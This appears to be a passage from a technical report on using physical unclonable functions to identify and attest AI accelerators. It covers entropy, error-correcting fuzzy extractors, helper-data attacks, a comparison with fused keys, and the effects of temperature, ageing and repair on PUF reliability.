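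Published estimates of min-entropy vary widely. Kietzmann and colleagues quote values from 0.7 to 0.9 per bit in the earlier literature. *DUFT* (2026), a proposal for authenticating devices by their SRAM, reports lower values of 0.41 for 32 Cypress memory chips and 0.45 for 28 STM32 microcontroller boards. It attributes these low values to a poor sample whose dies shared variations, and notes that other researchers had found almost ideal uniqueness in the same microcontroller.

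Small samples can explain only part of the shortfall. Chance alone makes some positions look biased, so 32 perfect chips would average about 0.8 by the formula above, still almost twice what *DUFT* found. Separate tests for patterns within each sequence of bits lowered the Cypress estimate to 0.38. At that rate, a 256-bit response has only about 97 bits of min-entropy.

The usual remedy is to read more memory. At 0.38 bits of min-entropy per cell, a chip needs about 674 SRAM cells to collect 256 bits, before any losses in error correction. That is less than 100 bytes, and a data-centre GPU has tens of megabytes of SRAM. Designers can therefore manage low min-entropy if they know about it, but it is dangerous to assume that every cell provides a full bit.

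Delay-based circuits have their own weaknesses. For the arbiter PUF in the radio tag, Herder and colleagues report that responses from different chips differed in about 128 of 256 bits, as they should, but repeated readings of one chip differed in about 10% of bits. *PUFs: Myth, Fact or Busted?*, which compared several designs in custom-made chips, found that responses from different ring-oscillator PUFs appeared independent but had low min-entropy, so an attacker could guess some responses with high probability.

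None of this evidence comes from an AI accelerator. The microcontrollers in the 708-chip study date from around 2012, and accelerators use much more advanced manufacturing processes. SRAM start-up patterns remain repeatable in chips made at 16, 14 and 7 nm. At 5 nm, NVIDIA's Kudva and colleagues report error rates 23 and 39 times lower after removing unstable cells from their PUF designs. They describe finding these cells by applying a small electrical bias to each cell and checking whether its output changes.

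These results concern repeatability, and a perfectly repeatable response can still be predictable. Before relying on a PUF in an accelerator, a buyer would want measurements of bias and min-entropy from many chips made by the same process.

Buyers can use ISO/IEC 20897 to specify the properties they require of a PUF. Its first part lists six requirements: steadiness, randomness, uniqueness, tamper-resistance, mathematical unclonability and physical unclonability. The second part, published in 2022, sets out how to test them by inspecting the design and comparing measured statistics with set thresholds. ISO/IEC is preparing a new edition of this part.

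Under the standard's procedure, the buyer specifies the requirements, and the vendor tests its own product and reports the results. That may be enough for an ordinary purchase, but a government that distrusts the vendor would want to test the chips itself. ISO/IEC also acknowledges that some requirements cannot be measured numerically. Testers can easily count differing bits, but they cannot directly measure how hard a PUF will be to copy with tools that do not exist yet.

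### What "unclonable" means

"Unclonable" means that not even the original manufacturer, with the complete design and the same factory, can deliberately make a second chip that matches the first. Gassend and colleagues call such a PUF "manufacturer resistant". Anyone who wanted a match would have to keep making and testing chips until they found one, which in the 256-bit example would take about 4 × 10¹⁵ chips on average.

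A more direct method is to modify a finished chip until it gives the desired response. Kietzmann and colleagues cite researchers who used a focused ion beam to clone the SRAM PUF of a common low-cost device. The attackers needed physical control of the device, which an accelerator's operator also has. A PUF is therefore physically unclonable only in the sense that cloning it is too expensive or too difficult with current technology.

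The claim does not cover the response data. Anyone who obtains the 256 bits in the example can store them on any computer as an ordinary 32-byte string. Herder and colleagues warn that once someone reveals a weak PUF's response, any device can emulate that PUF. With a strong PUF, an attacker can build what Gassend and colleagues call a "virtual counterfeit", a software model that calculates the right response to each challenge. ISO/IEC treats resistance to such models as a separate property, mathematical unclonability, and a PUF can be physically unclonable without having it.

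This rules out the simplest form of remote identification, in which a GPU sends its SRAM pattern to the verifier for comparison. The operator could record the pattern once and replay it from another machine, and a thief who stole the verifier's enrolment records could imitate every GPU listed in them. A weak PUF's response must therefore stay on the chip, which uses it to derive a key for signing the verifier's challenges. Tolerating 64 differing bits doesn't work here, because a signature fails if even one bit of the key is wrong. The chip must first turn its noisy response into exactly the same key every time.

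## From a noisy response to an attestation key

The chip makes its signing key by hashing a secret, so one wrong bit in the secret would give a private key that doesn't match the public key in the chip's certificate.

Uncorrected PUF bits would almost never give the right key. At a bit error rate of 5%, the chance of reading 128 bits without a mistake is 0.95¹²⁸, or about 1 in 700. A fuzzy extractor lets the chip correct its response using helper data, which is public and stored at enrolment. The resulting key is also close to uniform, meaning every possible key is about equally likely.

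### The code-offset method

An error-correcting code adds redundancy to a message so that a decoder can recover it after some of its bits have changed. The simplest is a repetition code. With five-fold repetition, 1 becomes 11111 and 0 becomes 00000, and the decoder takes the majority value, which corrects up to two errors. The valid strings, here 11111 and 00000, are called codewords.

The silicon determines the bits of a PUF response, so the response is not a codeword. The code-offset method therefore records the difference between the response and a random codeword. It computes this difference with XOR (⊕), which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match.

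At enrolment, the chip does the following:

1. It measures its response *r*, preferably several times, and takes the most common value of each bit.
2. It picks a random message and encodes it as a codeword *c*.
3. It stores the helper data *w* = *r* ⊕ *c* and discards *c*.

At every later start, it recovers the key:

1. It measures *r*′ = *r* ⊕ *e*, where *e* has a 1 wherever the new reading is wrong.
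2. It computes *r*′ ⊕ *w*, which equals *c* ⊕ *e*. This is the old codeword with the same errors.
3. It decodes this to get *c*, and computes *r* = *w* ⊕ *c*.
4. It hashes *r* to get the key.

With five PUF cells and five-fold repetition, the numbers might look like this:

| Value | Bits |
|---|---|
| Response at enrolment, *r* | 10110 |
| Random codeword, *c* | 11111 |
| Helper data, *w* = *r* ⊕ *c* | 01001 |
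| Later reading with one error, *r*′ | 10010 |
| *r*′ ⊕ *w* | 11011 |
| Decoded codeword | 11111 |
| Recovered response, *w* ⊕ *c* | 10110 |

In a common variant, the secret is the random message that *c* encodes rather than the response. The manufacturer can then give the chip a new key by storing new helper data.

### How much correction a key needs

Five-fold repetition fails when at least three of the five bits are wrong. If errors are independent and the bit error rate is 5%, the probability of this is

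10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012

A 128-bit key needs 128 groups of five. At least one group would fail in about 14% of starts, leaving the accelerator unable to reproduce its attestation key.

Designers usually add a second code to correct the errors that remain. BCH codes can be designed to correct a chosen number of errors in each block. The BCH (255, 131) code turns 131 bits into 255 and corrects up to 18 errors. The chip first takes the majority of each group of five PUF bits, then passes the 255 results to the BCH decoder.

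| Scheme | PUF bits | Failures at 5% error | Failures at 15% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction, 128-bit key | 128 | 99.9% | Almost 100% |
| Five-fold repetition, 128-bit key | 640 | 14% | 97% |
| Five-fold repetition and BCH, 131-bit secret | 1,275 | 3 × 10⁻²⁸ | 1 in 15,000 |

*Helper Data Algorithms for PUF-Based Key Generation* (Delvaux, Gu and colleagues, 2015) gives a common target of at most one failure in a million. The combined scheme easily meets this target at a 5% error rate but fails to meet it at 15%, so a designer has to plan for the error rate after years of heat and ageing. *A Survey on Physical Unclonable Function (PUF)-based Security Solutions* (2019) describes a ring-oscillator PUF on an FPGA that tolerated a 13% error rate. The PUF produced a 128-bit key in 5.62 milliseconds with a failure rate below one in a billion, using 2,052 bits of helper data.

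These calculations use an average error rate, although some cells are much less stable than others. Delvaux and colleagues show that reading the PUF several times and taking the majority value helps with the fairly stable cells but does little for the worst ones. Some chips also have more unstable cells than others, so a few chips can fail often even when the average failure rate is low.

NVIDIA researchers have worked on correcting much noisier PUFs. In *Serial Polar Automorphism Ensemble Decoders for Physical Unclonable Functions*, Rübenacke, Cammerer and colleagues (2025) assumed a worst-case error rate of 22% and targeted one failure in a million for a 312-bit secret. The best conventional design they found, a BCH code with seven-fold repetition, needs 7,161 PUF cells. Their design uses newer polar codes and needs 4,096.

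The decoder makes up to 32 attempts at each block and keeps the most likely result. Before each attempt, it shuffles the noisy bits in a way that turns any codeword into another codeword, so the same circuit can decode every version. This takes longer than decoding once, but decoding a PUF response has no strict time limit, and reusing a single decoder saves space on the chip.

### What the helper data gives away

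Anyone who reads the helper data 01001 in the example knows that *c* was either 00000 or 11111, so the response was either 01001 or 10110, two possibilities out of 32. The helper data has revealed four of the five bits of information, and the last one remains secret only if the two candidates are equally likely.

In general, a code that turns *k* bits into *n* bits has 2ᵏ codewords. As *On Error Correction for Physical Unclonable Functions* (2015) points out, someone who knows the helper data faces at most 2ᵏ possible responses, however long the response is. If each PUF bit has *h* bits of min-entropy, the secret is guaranteed to keep at least

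*n* × *h* − (*n* − *k*)

bits. The combined code above has *n* = 1,275 and *k* = 131, so the helper data can leak up to 1,144 bits. If the PUF bits are perfect, 131 bits remain, enough for a 128-bit key. If each has 0.95 bits of min-entropy, the response starts with about 1,211 bits and the guarantee falls to 67. A 5% shortfall in the quality of the PUF has therefore halved the guaranteed strength of the key.

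The formula guarantees nothing below about 0.90 bits per cell, and most published estimates for SRAM are at or below that level. Reading more cells does not help, because each extra block leaks at least as much as it contributes. The designer has to find quieter cells, which need less redundancy, or remove the bias first. At 0.95 bits per cell, the formula guarantees about a third of the polar design's 312 bits and none of the secret in the conventional BCH design.

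The guarantee is pessimistic when independent bias is the only defect. For that case, Delvaux and colleagues derived an exact formula for how much a repetition code leaks. A group of five cells with 0.95 bits each keeps about 0.91 bits, compared with the guaranteed 0.75. Applying their formula to the repetition code and the general limit to the BCH code raises the guarantee from 67 bits to about 107. This is still too little for a 128-bit key, and the higher guarantee does not apply if neighbouring cells are correlated.

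One way to remove bias is to take the cells in pairs and discard every pair whose two values match. If 60% of cells hold a 1 and the cells are independent, the pairs 10 and 01 each occur with probability 0.24, so the first bit of each remaining pair is unbiased. This method needs many cells, about four per useful bit, and the chip must also store which pairs it kept.

Kietzmann and colleagues balanced these effects in their microcontrollers by combining five-fold repetition with a Golay code, which doubles the length of its input. This design uses 240 bytes of SRAM and leaves 144 bits of entropy, above the recommended 128. The other settings they tried failed too often or left too little entropy.

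### Tampering with helper data

Many designs keep helper data in ordinary memory outside the chip, where the operator can read and change it. Flipping one bit of *w* has the same effect on the decoder as an error in the response. The operator can flip chosen bits, restart the chip and see whether it still signs correctly. With enough restarts, the changes in the failure rate show which cells are unreliable.

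Designs that select stable cells have a more serious weakness. Their helper data includes a list of the cells to read. If an attacker edits the list so that the chip reads cell 18 instead of cell 17, and the chip still produces the correct key, both cells hold the same value. Delvaux and colleagues explain that repeating this can reveal whether each bit matches the others, which leaves only two candidates for the whole response. A later stage of error correction makes the attack harder, but an attacker may be able to get around it. Several published ring-oscillator PUF designs are vulnerable to manipulation that recovers part or all of the key.

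Another danger arises when a chip splits a long response into sections and decodes each one separately. If an attacker can test guesses about one section at a time, a secret made of four 32-bit sections takes about 2³⁴ guesses instead of 2¹²⁸. Delvaux and colleagues found that linear codes, in which the XOR of two codewords is always another codeword, resist the version of this attack that they studied. Repetition, BCH and polar codes are all linear, but *Building Secure SRAM PUF Key Generators on Resource Constrained Devices* (2019) warns that some combinations of code and decoder do not keep the key safe.

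Hashing the response is a partial defence, because a known change to the response no longer causes a known change to the key. Another is to make the helper data hard to alter. Rübenacke and colleagues store it in fuses. Rambus, which sells security designs to chip makers, promotes encrypted helper data as protection against tampering, although encryption alone does not necessarily detect a change.

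A robust fuzzy extractor is meant to detect altered helper data and refuse to produce a key. But Becker (2017) showed that the original construction, which has a security proof, cannot correct enough errors for a practical PUF. An accelerator's manufacturer could instead sign the helper data, which is simpler. Secure boot already checks signatures against a public key that the chip trusts, so the chip could check this signature too before it reads the PUF. An attacker would then have to change the data inside the chip, after the check.

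### From PUF to signature in the Sanctum processor

Sanctum, a research processor from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, shows how a PUF key can support remote attestation. *Secure Boot and Remote Attestation in the Sanctum Processor* (Lebedev, Hogan and Devadas, 2018) describes a prototype built on an FPGA and assumes an honest but curious manufacturer, which makes the chip correctly but may try to learn its private key.

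Sanctum's PUF is an array of ring-oscillator pairs. Each pair produces a bit, and the size of the difference between the pair's two counts indicates how reliable that bit is. Sanctum uses this reliability information in a trapdoor computational fuzzy extractor, a method that Herder, Ren and others proposed.

At enrolment, the chip generates a random 128-bit secret *s* and computes

*b* = *As* + *e*

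where *A* is a public table of random bits with 256 rows, *e* is the 256-bit PUF response, and all the arithmetic is modulo 2. Each row adds up a different selection of the bits of *s*, and one PUF bit hides the result. The values *A* and *b* are the public helper data.

On a later startup, the chip reads the PUF again and keeps the 128 most reliable bits. This leaves 128 equations in 128 unknowns, which it solves for *s*. About 71% of random selections give equations without a unique solution, so the chip tries 3.5 selections on average. An attacker has the same equations but does not know the PUF bits. Security depends on the difficulty of a variant of Learning Parity with Noise, a problem with no known efficient solution. The reliability information acts as the trapdoor, and the chip does not need to store it because it measures it afresh each time.

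The complete start-up sequence has seven steps:

1. One processor core runs code from read-only memory while the others wait. It clears the memory so that nothing from an earlier session remains.
2. It reads the PUF and recovers *s*.
3. It hashes *s* to produce the device's private and public keys.
4. It loads the next piece of software, called the security monitor, and hashes it.
5. It combines the private device key with that hash to derive a second key pair, for the security monitor.
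6. It signs the monitor's hash and public key with the private device key.
7. It erases the private device key, disables the PUF until the next reset and starts the monitor.

The manufacturer signed the device's public key at enrolment. A remote verifier checks that signature, then the device's signature on the monitor, then the monitor's signature on the current session. As with NVIDIA's attestation key, mixing in the hash ensures that a malicious monitor can leak only its own key.

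A fuse ensures the chip enrols only once. Without it, the manufacturer could enrol the chip many times and use the results to learn about the PUF.

The PUF added little to the start-up time. In a simulated 1 GHz system, the start-up sequence took less than 2.4 seconds, including 2.35 seconds to clear a gigabyte of memory. The read-only code grew from 53 KB without the PUF to 75 KB with it. An alternative design puts only 1.5 KB of code on the chip. This code loads the rest from ordinary memory and checks its hash.

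The evidence for reliability is thinner. Lebedev and colleagues read 512 oscillator pairs 1,024 times over several hours and found no errors among the most reliable 90%, but they did this at about 22 °C in ordinary conditions. For a car's temperature range, they cite earlier work that recommends 450 pairs for a 128-bit secret.

### PUFs and layered identities

Sanctum's start-up sequence resembles the Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), a Trusted Computing Group standard whose pattern NVIDIA's GPUs also appear to follow. DICE can continue through several layers of software, each measuring the next and deriving a new secret for it. Replacing a fused secret at the start of the chain with one from a PUF would require no change to the later steps.

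Sisinni, Ferro and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware-Rooted Device Identity for IoT*, implemented this combination on an FPGA board. Their chip generates a random device secret, repeats each bit between 5 and 13 times, and XORs the result with the response of a ring-oscillator PUF to make the helper data. At each start it recovers the secret, derives a device key and checks that this key matches its certificate. If the key does not match, the chip does not start. The layers above receive derived secrets, so they can prove which software is running without access to the device secret.

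The chip discarded the least stable 10% of comparisons, which reduced the share of PUF bits that differed between readings from 0–2% to 0–0.2%. In a separate test, the system recovered a 512-bit key correctly a million times. The security features added less than 1% to the start-up time, but about 82% of that time was spent copying data from a memory card, so any addition would look small. Enrolment took about 29 minutes per device, but a factory could enrol many devices at once.

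The chip can also renew its key by generating a new random secret and new helper data, after which the manufacturer certifies the new key. This works well if the certificate has expired. It is riskier if the old device secret has leaked, because that secret and the old helper data together reveal the PUF response. An attacker could then use the new helper data to calculate the new secret, unless the renewal used a different part of the PUF.

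Sisinni and colleagues assume that a physical attacker can reach the connections and memory outside the chip but cannot tamper with the silicon. They do not claim that their helper data resists leakage, and they leave signed helper data for future work. These limits are reasonable for a factory sensor, but they exclude some of the attacks that matter most when a government wants to check smuggled accelerators.

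### Using the PUF without a key

Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2024) argue in *Teamwork Makes TEE Work* that deriving a key from a PUF wastes much of its value, because an attacker who has the key can forge reports whether it came from a PUF or a fuse. Their system, Janus, is for enclaves, isolated areas of a processor that protect a program from the rest of the computer. Janus feeds the program's measurement through the PUF itself, so that the response depends on both the program and the physical device. It also spreads verification across several parties, using programs on a shared ledger, so that users don't have to trust a single verification service.

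This removes the single key, but a verifier cannot check a PUF response with just a public key, as it could a digital signature. The verifier must already know something about how the PUF behaves, and an attacker may be able to build a software model of the PUF.

In tests, attestation with the PUF took about 5 milliseconds on a Dell server and 510 milliseconds on a small NXP board. The NXP board had a built-in SRAM PUF, but the server was connected to a separate PUF, so the response identified that PUF rather than the server's processor. Zhang and colleagues assume that processors with suitable built-in PUFs are available, and leave adding them to existing designs to others. Janus therefore demonstrates a protocol without showing that an accelerator could run it.

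### Is a PUF key better than a fused key?

Both kinds of key can sign the same attestation report. They differ mainly in where the secret is while the chip is off, and in what can go wrong when the chip starts.

| | Fused key | PUF key |
|---|---|---|
| With the power off | The key remains in the fuses | No key exists, only the helper data and the physical differences in the silicon |
| While signing | The key is present in the chip's circuits | The same |
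| Who else may know it | The factory, if it generated the key outside the chip | Nobody, if the chip does not reveal its response at enrolment |
| Starting up | The chip reads the same value each time | Recovery can fail if there are too many errors |
| Storage | The key itself | Helper data, often much longer than the key |
| Genuineness | Somebody must certify the public key | The same |

Delvaux and colleagues argue that stored keys are vulnerable because they are permanent and electrically robust, whereas a PUF's secret is hidden in the structure of the silicon. Cutting into the chip may also damage the PUF and destroy the secret. This protection is not guaranteed, since researchers have already used a focused ion beam to clone an SRAM PUF. Rübenacke and colleagues' description of PUFs as protecting against attackers even when they use "intrusive or destructive techniques" is therefore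 too strong as a general claim.

Sceptics such as Zhang and colleagues object that a leaked PUF key is as damaging as any other. Lebedev and colleagues acknowledge that their start-up and attestation protocols would work equally well with a stored key. They add that a chip can generate its own random key and store it internally, which keeps the key secret from the manufacturer without a PUF. The advantage listed in the table, that a PUF keeps the key secret from the factory, therefore applies only in comparison with keys that come from outside the chip.

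PUFs do not remove the need for permanent storage either. Wang and Orshansky note in *Efficient Helper Data Reduction in SRAM PUFs via Lossy Compression* that FPGAs often have only expensive one-time-programmable memory, such as fuses, for helper data. In the polar design, the helper data for a 312-bit secret takes 4,096 fuse bits, 13 times as many as the secret itself would take. But reading those fuses would not be enough to obtain the secret.

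How much a PUF helps depends on the attacker's easiest route to the key. If that route is reading the fuses of an unpowered die, a PUF removes it, and the attacker has to work on delicate circuits, probably while the chip is running. If it is easier to exploit faulty firmware or measure the chip's power use while it signs, a PUF makes no difference. An operator who has the GPU can switch it on whenever necessary, so the absence of a key when the power is off hinders them less than it would a thief with a dead chip. There appears to be no published comparison of how difficult these attacks are on a data-centre GPU.

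A chip can also combine a PUF with a fused key. According to Lebedev and colleagues, Intel's patents for its SGX enclave technology disclose a PUF that works with a disguised fused key to produce the device's key. An attacker who read only the fuses or only the PUF response could not derive the device's key from it.

Whichever kind of key the chip uses, the certificate is the verifier's only evidence of where the key came from. Its issuer must have had good reason to believe, at enrolment, that the public key came from the chip.

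## How heat, voltage, ageing and repair change a PUF

Enrolment usually records a PUF's responses when the chip is new and at room temperature. The accelerator may then run hot for years, but it must still present the same identity to the verifier. Noise and temperature change a PUF's response temporarily. Some of the change caused by ageing is permanent, and a repair can change the device suddenly.

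### Noise and temperature

Electrons in a warm conductor move at random, which causes small voltage fluctuations called thermal noise. It affects only the minority of SRAM cells whose two inverters match closely. *Long-term continuous assessment of SRAM PUF and source of random numbers*, a two-year test of Arduino microcontroller boards, found that, at the start, about 86% of cells gave the same value 1,000 times in a row.

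Heat increases the noise in these cells, but it also tends to increase the mismatch between transistors, which strengthens each cell's preference for 0 or 1. *Reliability Analysis of FinFET-Based SRAM PUFs* (Masoumian, Selimis and colleagues, 2022) tested how far the two effects cancel by heating and cooling three commercial chips and comparing each start-up pattern with one recorded at 25 °C. Temperature made little difference, and the highest bit error rates were about 14% for a 16 nm NVIDIA chip, 10% for a 14 nm NXP chip and 11% for a 7 nm Xilinx chip. Earlier work on older 40 nm chips had found error rates of up to 28%.

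These results are encouraging for accelerators, because all three chips use FinFETs, transistors with a raised, fin-shaped channel that manufacturers adopted for advanced processes. The NVIDIA chip came from a Jetson TX2, a small computer for running AI in robots and cameras, so it is related to data-centre GPUs but much smaller. Simulations in the same study also suggest that fast chips are more reliable, since cells built from high-performance transistors had error rates of 1–3%, compared with 6–12% for low-power ones. Masoumian, Selimis and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Static Noise Margin for FinFET based SRAM PUFs*, had likewise found that high-performance cells were more lopsided, and that heating a cell from −10 to 120 °C changed its balance by only about 1%.

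Heat can also make a response easier to guess. In *Modeling and Analysis of SRAM PUF Bias Patterns* (2023), Masoumian, Maes and colleagues found stripes in the start-up pattern of the 7 nm chip, with alternating groups of 32 bits biased towards 1 and towards 0. The stripes were faint at 0 °C, but by 45 °C the share of 1s had moved towards 58% in half the groups and towards 42% in the rest. The wiring is the likely cause, since the two inverters in a cell draw power through slightly different lines and designers mirror the layout of neighbouring cells. A manufacturer that enrolled GPUs still hot from factory testing might therefore record a more predictable secret than one that let them cool first.

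### Supply voltage

The level of the supply voltage hardly affects an SRAM PUF, because both inverters receive the same supply. *Detecting Recycled Commodity SoCs* (2017) varied the supply of three microcontroller boards between 3.125 and 3.50 volts and found a negligible effect.

How fast the voltage rises, called the ramp, can matter more. In simulations, Masoumian and colleagues found that a faster ramp strengthened the stripes and a slower one slightly reduced errors. Kietzmann and colleagues note that a designer can adjust the ramp to offset some of temperature's effects.

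Delay-based PUFs are more sensitive to voltage, because a lower voltage slows every gate. Comparing two ring oscillators on the same die cancels most of the change, as it does for heat, but only if both rings receive the same voltage while the circuit counts their oscillations.

### Why an SRAM cell ages toward the opposite value

A transistor gradually wears out while it is switched on. Charge builds up in and around the thin insulating layer under its control terminal, so the transistor needs a higher voltage to start conducting. Engineers call this bias temperature instability (BTI). Heat and high voltage speed it up. In many chips it mainly affects PMOS transistors, the ones that pull an output up to the supply voltage.

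Each inverter in an SRAM cell has one PMOS transistor. Suppose that transistor A has a threshold of 300 millivolts and transistor B has one of 310. At start-up A conducts first, wins the race, and the cell settles at 1. What happens next depends on the value the cell holds:

1. While the cell holds 1, A stays on and B stays off, so only A ages.
2. After some months, A's threshold has risen to 309 millivolts. The two sides are now almost equal, and noise often decides the start-up value.
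3. When A reaches 312 millivolts, B usually wins, and the cell starts up as 0.

The cell has aged toward the opposite of its original value because the transistor that turns on first also wears out. The process is partly self-limiting, because once the cell starts up as 0, B stays on and ages instead, which pushes the balance back.

A chip can prevent this drift by writing the inverse value into the cell after reading the PUF. The cell above would then hold 0, so B would age instead of A. With A still at 300 millivolts and B at 320, the cell would start up as 1 more reliably than when it was new.

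Maes and van der Leest (2014), in *Countering the effects of silicon aging on SRAM PUFs*, tested this idea on 65 nm memory by storing different data during accelerated ageing. Many patterns caused less drift than leaving the start-up values in place, and some made the PUF more reliable over time. The method needs no change to the circuit, but it requires memory that nothing else overwrites, and it leaves an exact inverse of the secret response there for as long as the chip is on. Anyone who could read that memory could recover the response by flipping every bit, so the chip has to block access to it.

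Besides BTI, transistors also wear from hot carriers, which are fast-moving electrons or holes that lodge in the insulating layer, mostly when a transistor switches. This damage is largely permanent. *Reliability improvement of SRAM PUFs based on a detailed experimental study* (Santana-Andreo, Saraza-Canflanca and colleagues, 2024) describes a related effect in transistors that are off but have a high voltage across them. Both kinds of stress act on a cell that is only storing a bit, since half its transistors are off, so storing the inverse value can't control all of the cell's wear.

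### How much PUFs age in tests

Researchers can let a chip age naturally, which takes years, or speed the process up with heat or extra voltage. The table compares one test of natural ageing with two of accelerated ageing. The 14 nm results come from *Modeling and Analysis of Aging Impact on SRAM PUFs* (Masoumian, Maes and colleagues, 2025).

| Study | Memory | Conditions | Bit error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
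| Two-year Arduino test | 16 boards | Room temperature and normal voltage for two years | 2.49% at first, 2.97% at the end |
| Masoumian and colleagues (2025) | Two memories in each of two 14 nm chips | 75 °C for up to 18 weeks | 4–6% at first, still below 13% at the end |
| Santana-Andreo and colleagues | 832 cells, 65 nm | 2.5 volts instead of 1.2 for under three hours | 0.78% at first, 7.93% after stress, 5.33% after 14 days without power |

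The two-year test ran under the most natural conditions, but on the hardware least like a GPU. Rui Wang and three colleagues at Intrinsic ID, a PUF company that Synopsys later bought, switched each board on and off about 11 million times and collected some 175 million readings. The errors grew faster in the first year than in the second. The team concludes that accelerated tests had exaggerated ageing, because in an earlier accelerated test on 65 nm chips the error rate rose from 5.3% to 7.2% over the equivalent of two years. However, the two tests used different chips, so acceleration may not explain the whole difference.

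Ageing looks much faster at 14 nm. Masoumian and colleagues report a monthly increase of 1 to 1.2% and compare it with 0.74% for the Arduino boards, but the two figures use different units. The first is in percentage points, so a rate of 5% would become about 6% after a month. The second is relative, so a rate of 2.49% would become about 2.51%. In percentage points, the 14 nm memories aged 50 to 60 times as fast as the Arduino boards.

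Ageing normally slows down, so that rate of one point a month should not be extended in a straight line. Doing so would put the error rate above 40% after three years, close to the 50% of a random response. In the same study's simulation of about three years of ageing, 17.5% of cells needed correction, or 4.5% when they stored the inverse of their start-up values. On the physical chips, too, errors rose when cells kept their start-up values and fell when they held the inverse.

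To convert weeks in an oven into years of use, engineers calculate an acceleration factor. With the constants that Masoumian and colleagues chose, it is

*AF* = (*V*ₛ / *V*ₙ)¹⁴ × exp(928 × (1/*T*ₙ − 1/*T*ₛ))

where *V*ₛ and *T*ₛ are the voltage and temperature during the test, *V*ₙ and *T*ₙ are those in normal use, and temperatures are in kelvin. Testing at 75 °C instead of 25 °C gives a factor of only 1.56, so 18 weeks in the oven represent about half a year at room temperature. Voltage has a much greater effect, and 10% extra would give a factor of 3.8. The result depends heavily on the constants, which differ between manufacturing processes.

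Some of the damage heals when the power is off. In Santana-Andreo and colleagues' test, almost all of the recovery came within the first day and a half. Of 788 cells that never erred when new, 91 became unstable under stress. After 14 days without power, 732 of the 788 were stable, but 43 had not recovered at any of the later readings. A few cells changed from always starting up as one value to always starting up as the other.

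Ring oscillators slow down with age. In *NonSense*, Cetin, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2026) kept a small FPGA at 85 °C with 20% extra voltage and a heavy workload. After 535 hours, one oscillator had slowed from 202.3 to 197 MHz (about 2.6%), with roughly two-thirds of the change in the first 60 hours. A PUF that compares two rings is unaffected if both slow down equally, but its output bit can change if their speeds were nearly equal to begin with or if one ring has been used more heavily.

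### What years in a data centre would add

Accelerators in use face harsher conditions than those in most of these tests. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes a cluster whose operators initially planned for 960 watts per GPU in NVIDIA's GB200 systems. During training, thousands of GPUs compute and then exchange results in step. When they do, a GPU's power use can fall from peak to idle within milliseconds, as Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues explain in *EasyRider* (2026).

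The swings should not disturb an SRAM PUF directly, because the chip reads it only at start-up, before the workload begins, but they can still heat and cool the die repeatedly. A ring-oscillator PUF that the chip reads during a job would also be exposed to any disturbance in the supply voltage. Some operators smooth out the swings by running dummy calculations while the GPUs wait for data, which keeps the voltage steadier but gives the dies less time to cool.

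| Condition in service | Closest test | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Years of continuous work | 14 nm memory at 75 °C for 18 weeks | Five years at 75 °C would last about 14 times as long |
| Restarting while hot | Start-up patterns from 16, 14 and 7 nm chips at different temperatures | A large die with hot and cool areas |
| Fast power swings | None of the studies above | The effect on a PUF during real AI training |
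| Repeated restarts | About 11 million power cycles for each Arduino board | Weeks of uninterrupted work between restarts |
| Storage and transport | 65 nm cells without power for 14 days | Longer periods, vibration and shock |

The gap for restarts is less serious than it looks, since no GPU will restart 11 million times. Storage deserves more attention, because a GPU that has spent three months in a warehouse will have recovered from some of its ageing. Its PUF may therefore match the enrolment record better than it did just before storage.

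Synopsys has tested its SRAM PUFs over a wider range. *SRAM PUF* (Bijnens and van der Leest, 2024) lists temperatures from −55 to 150 °C, voltages 20% above and below normal, and humidity up to 80%, with average noise below about 15%. *Industry's First Certified Automotive-Grade PUF* (Neustadter, Schrijen and Simons, 2026) also reports decades of simulated ageing and more than 1.5 billion devices in use. Both articles are marketing material and give too little detail for a buyer to check the claims. The 14 nm and 7 nm studies also come largely from Intrinsic ID and Synopsys employees, but describe their methods in much more detail. Nobody appears to have published a long ageing test of a PUF in a data-centre GPU.

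### When a repair looks like tampering

Repairs can also change an accelerator's attestation evidence. Data-centre GPUs use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies inside the GPU's package, and this memory sometimes fails. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) reports ten double-bit memory errors among the H100s of one supercomputer, and five cases in which a GPU failed to replace a bad row of memory with a spare.

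NVIDIA has a repair for some Hopper GPUs whose HBM3 memory develops a faulty channel, one of the parallel paths to the memory. Diagnostic software, which a customer runs before returning a GPU, blows fuses that permanently disable the channel. The GPU can then be used again instead of being scrapped.

The repair changes the hardware measurements that a verifier checks during attestation. Drivers older than version 550.127.05 did not accept the new values, so repaired GPUs failed attestation with a measurement mismatch. NVIDIA explained in an advisory that these failures were not a security vulnerability. NVIDIA told customers to update the driver, and to show the advisory to their security teams if a GPU failed attestation before the update.

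The GPU in this case was genuine, its die was the enrolled one, and its owner had followed the manufacturer's instructions. The verifier had correctly detected a hardware change, but the mismatch alone couldn't show whether the cause was an approved repair or something worse. An operator who had tampered with a GPU could have blamed the repair too. It is better to update the driver and repeat the attestation than to accept the explanation, because a GPU changed only by the approved repair should then pass.

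A PUF on the computing die would probably have survived this repair, since disabling a memory channel does not alter the transistors that the PUF measures. But if the helper data is in a memory chip on the board, a technician who moves the package to a new board must copy that data too, or the GPU can't rebuild its key. If the technician replaces the package, the PUF should fail to match because the die is different.

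### Comparing the remedies

The simplest way to reduce errors is to leave out the cells that cause them. Santana-Andreo and colleagues lowered the supply voltage until each cell lost its stored value, to measure how strongly it was biased towards 0 or 1. Of 832 cells, the 223 with the strongest bias made no errors throughout the test. Checking only whether a cell is stable when new is less reliable, because 91 cells that passed this check later became unstable.

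*ASCH-PUF* (2023) describes a circuit that finds weak cells by skewing them. In one version, the chip had to discard 24% of its cells to eliminate observed errors. After 96 hours of accelerated ageing, equivalent to several years of use, it needed to discard less than 26%. This test covered only two chips. *SRAM-based Physically Unclonable Function using Lightweight Hamming-Code Fuzzy Extractor* (2025) reports that selecting stable cells on an ordinary microcontroller kept errors to 1% at 25 °C, 1.33% at 40–80 °C and 1.67% after five hours of running. Five hours is too short to reveal much about ageing.

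Majority voting reduces errors from noise, but it cannot correct a cell that ageing has flipped completely, because every reading will be wrong. With SRAM, each extra reading also requires another power cycle.

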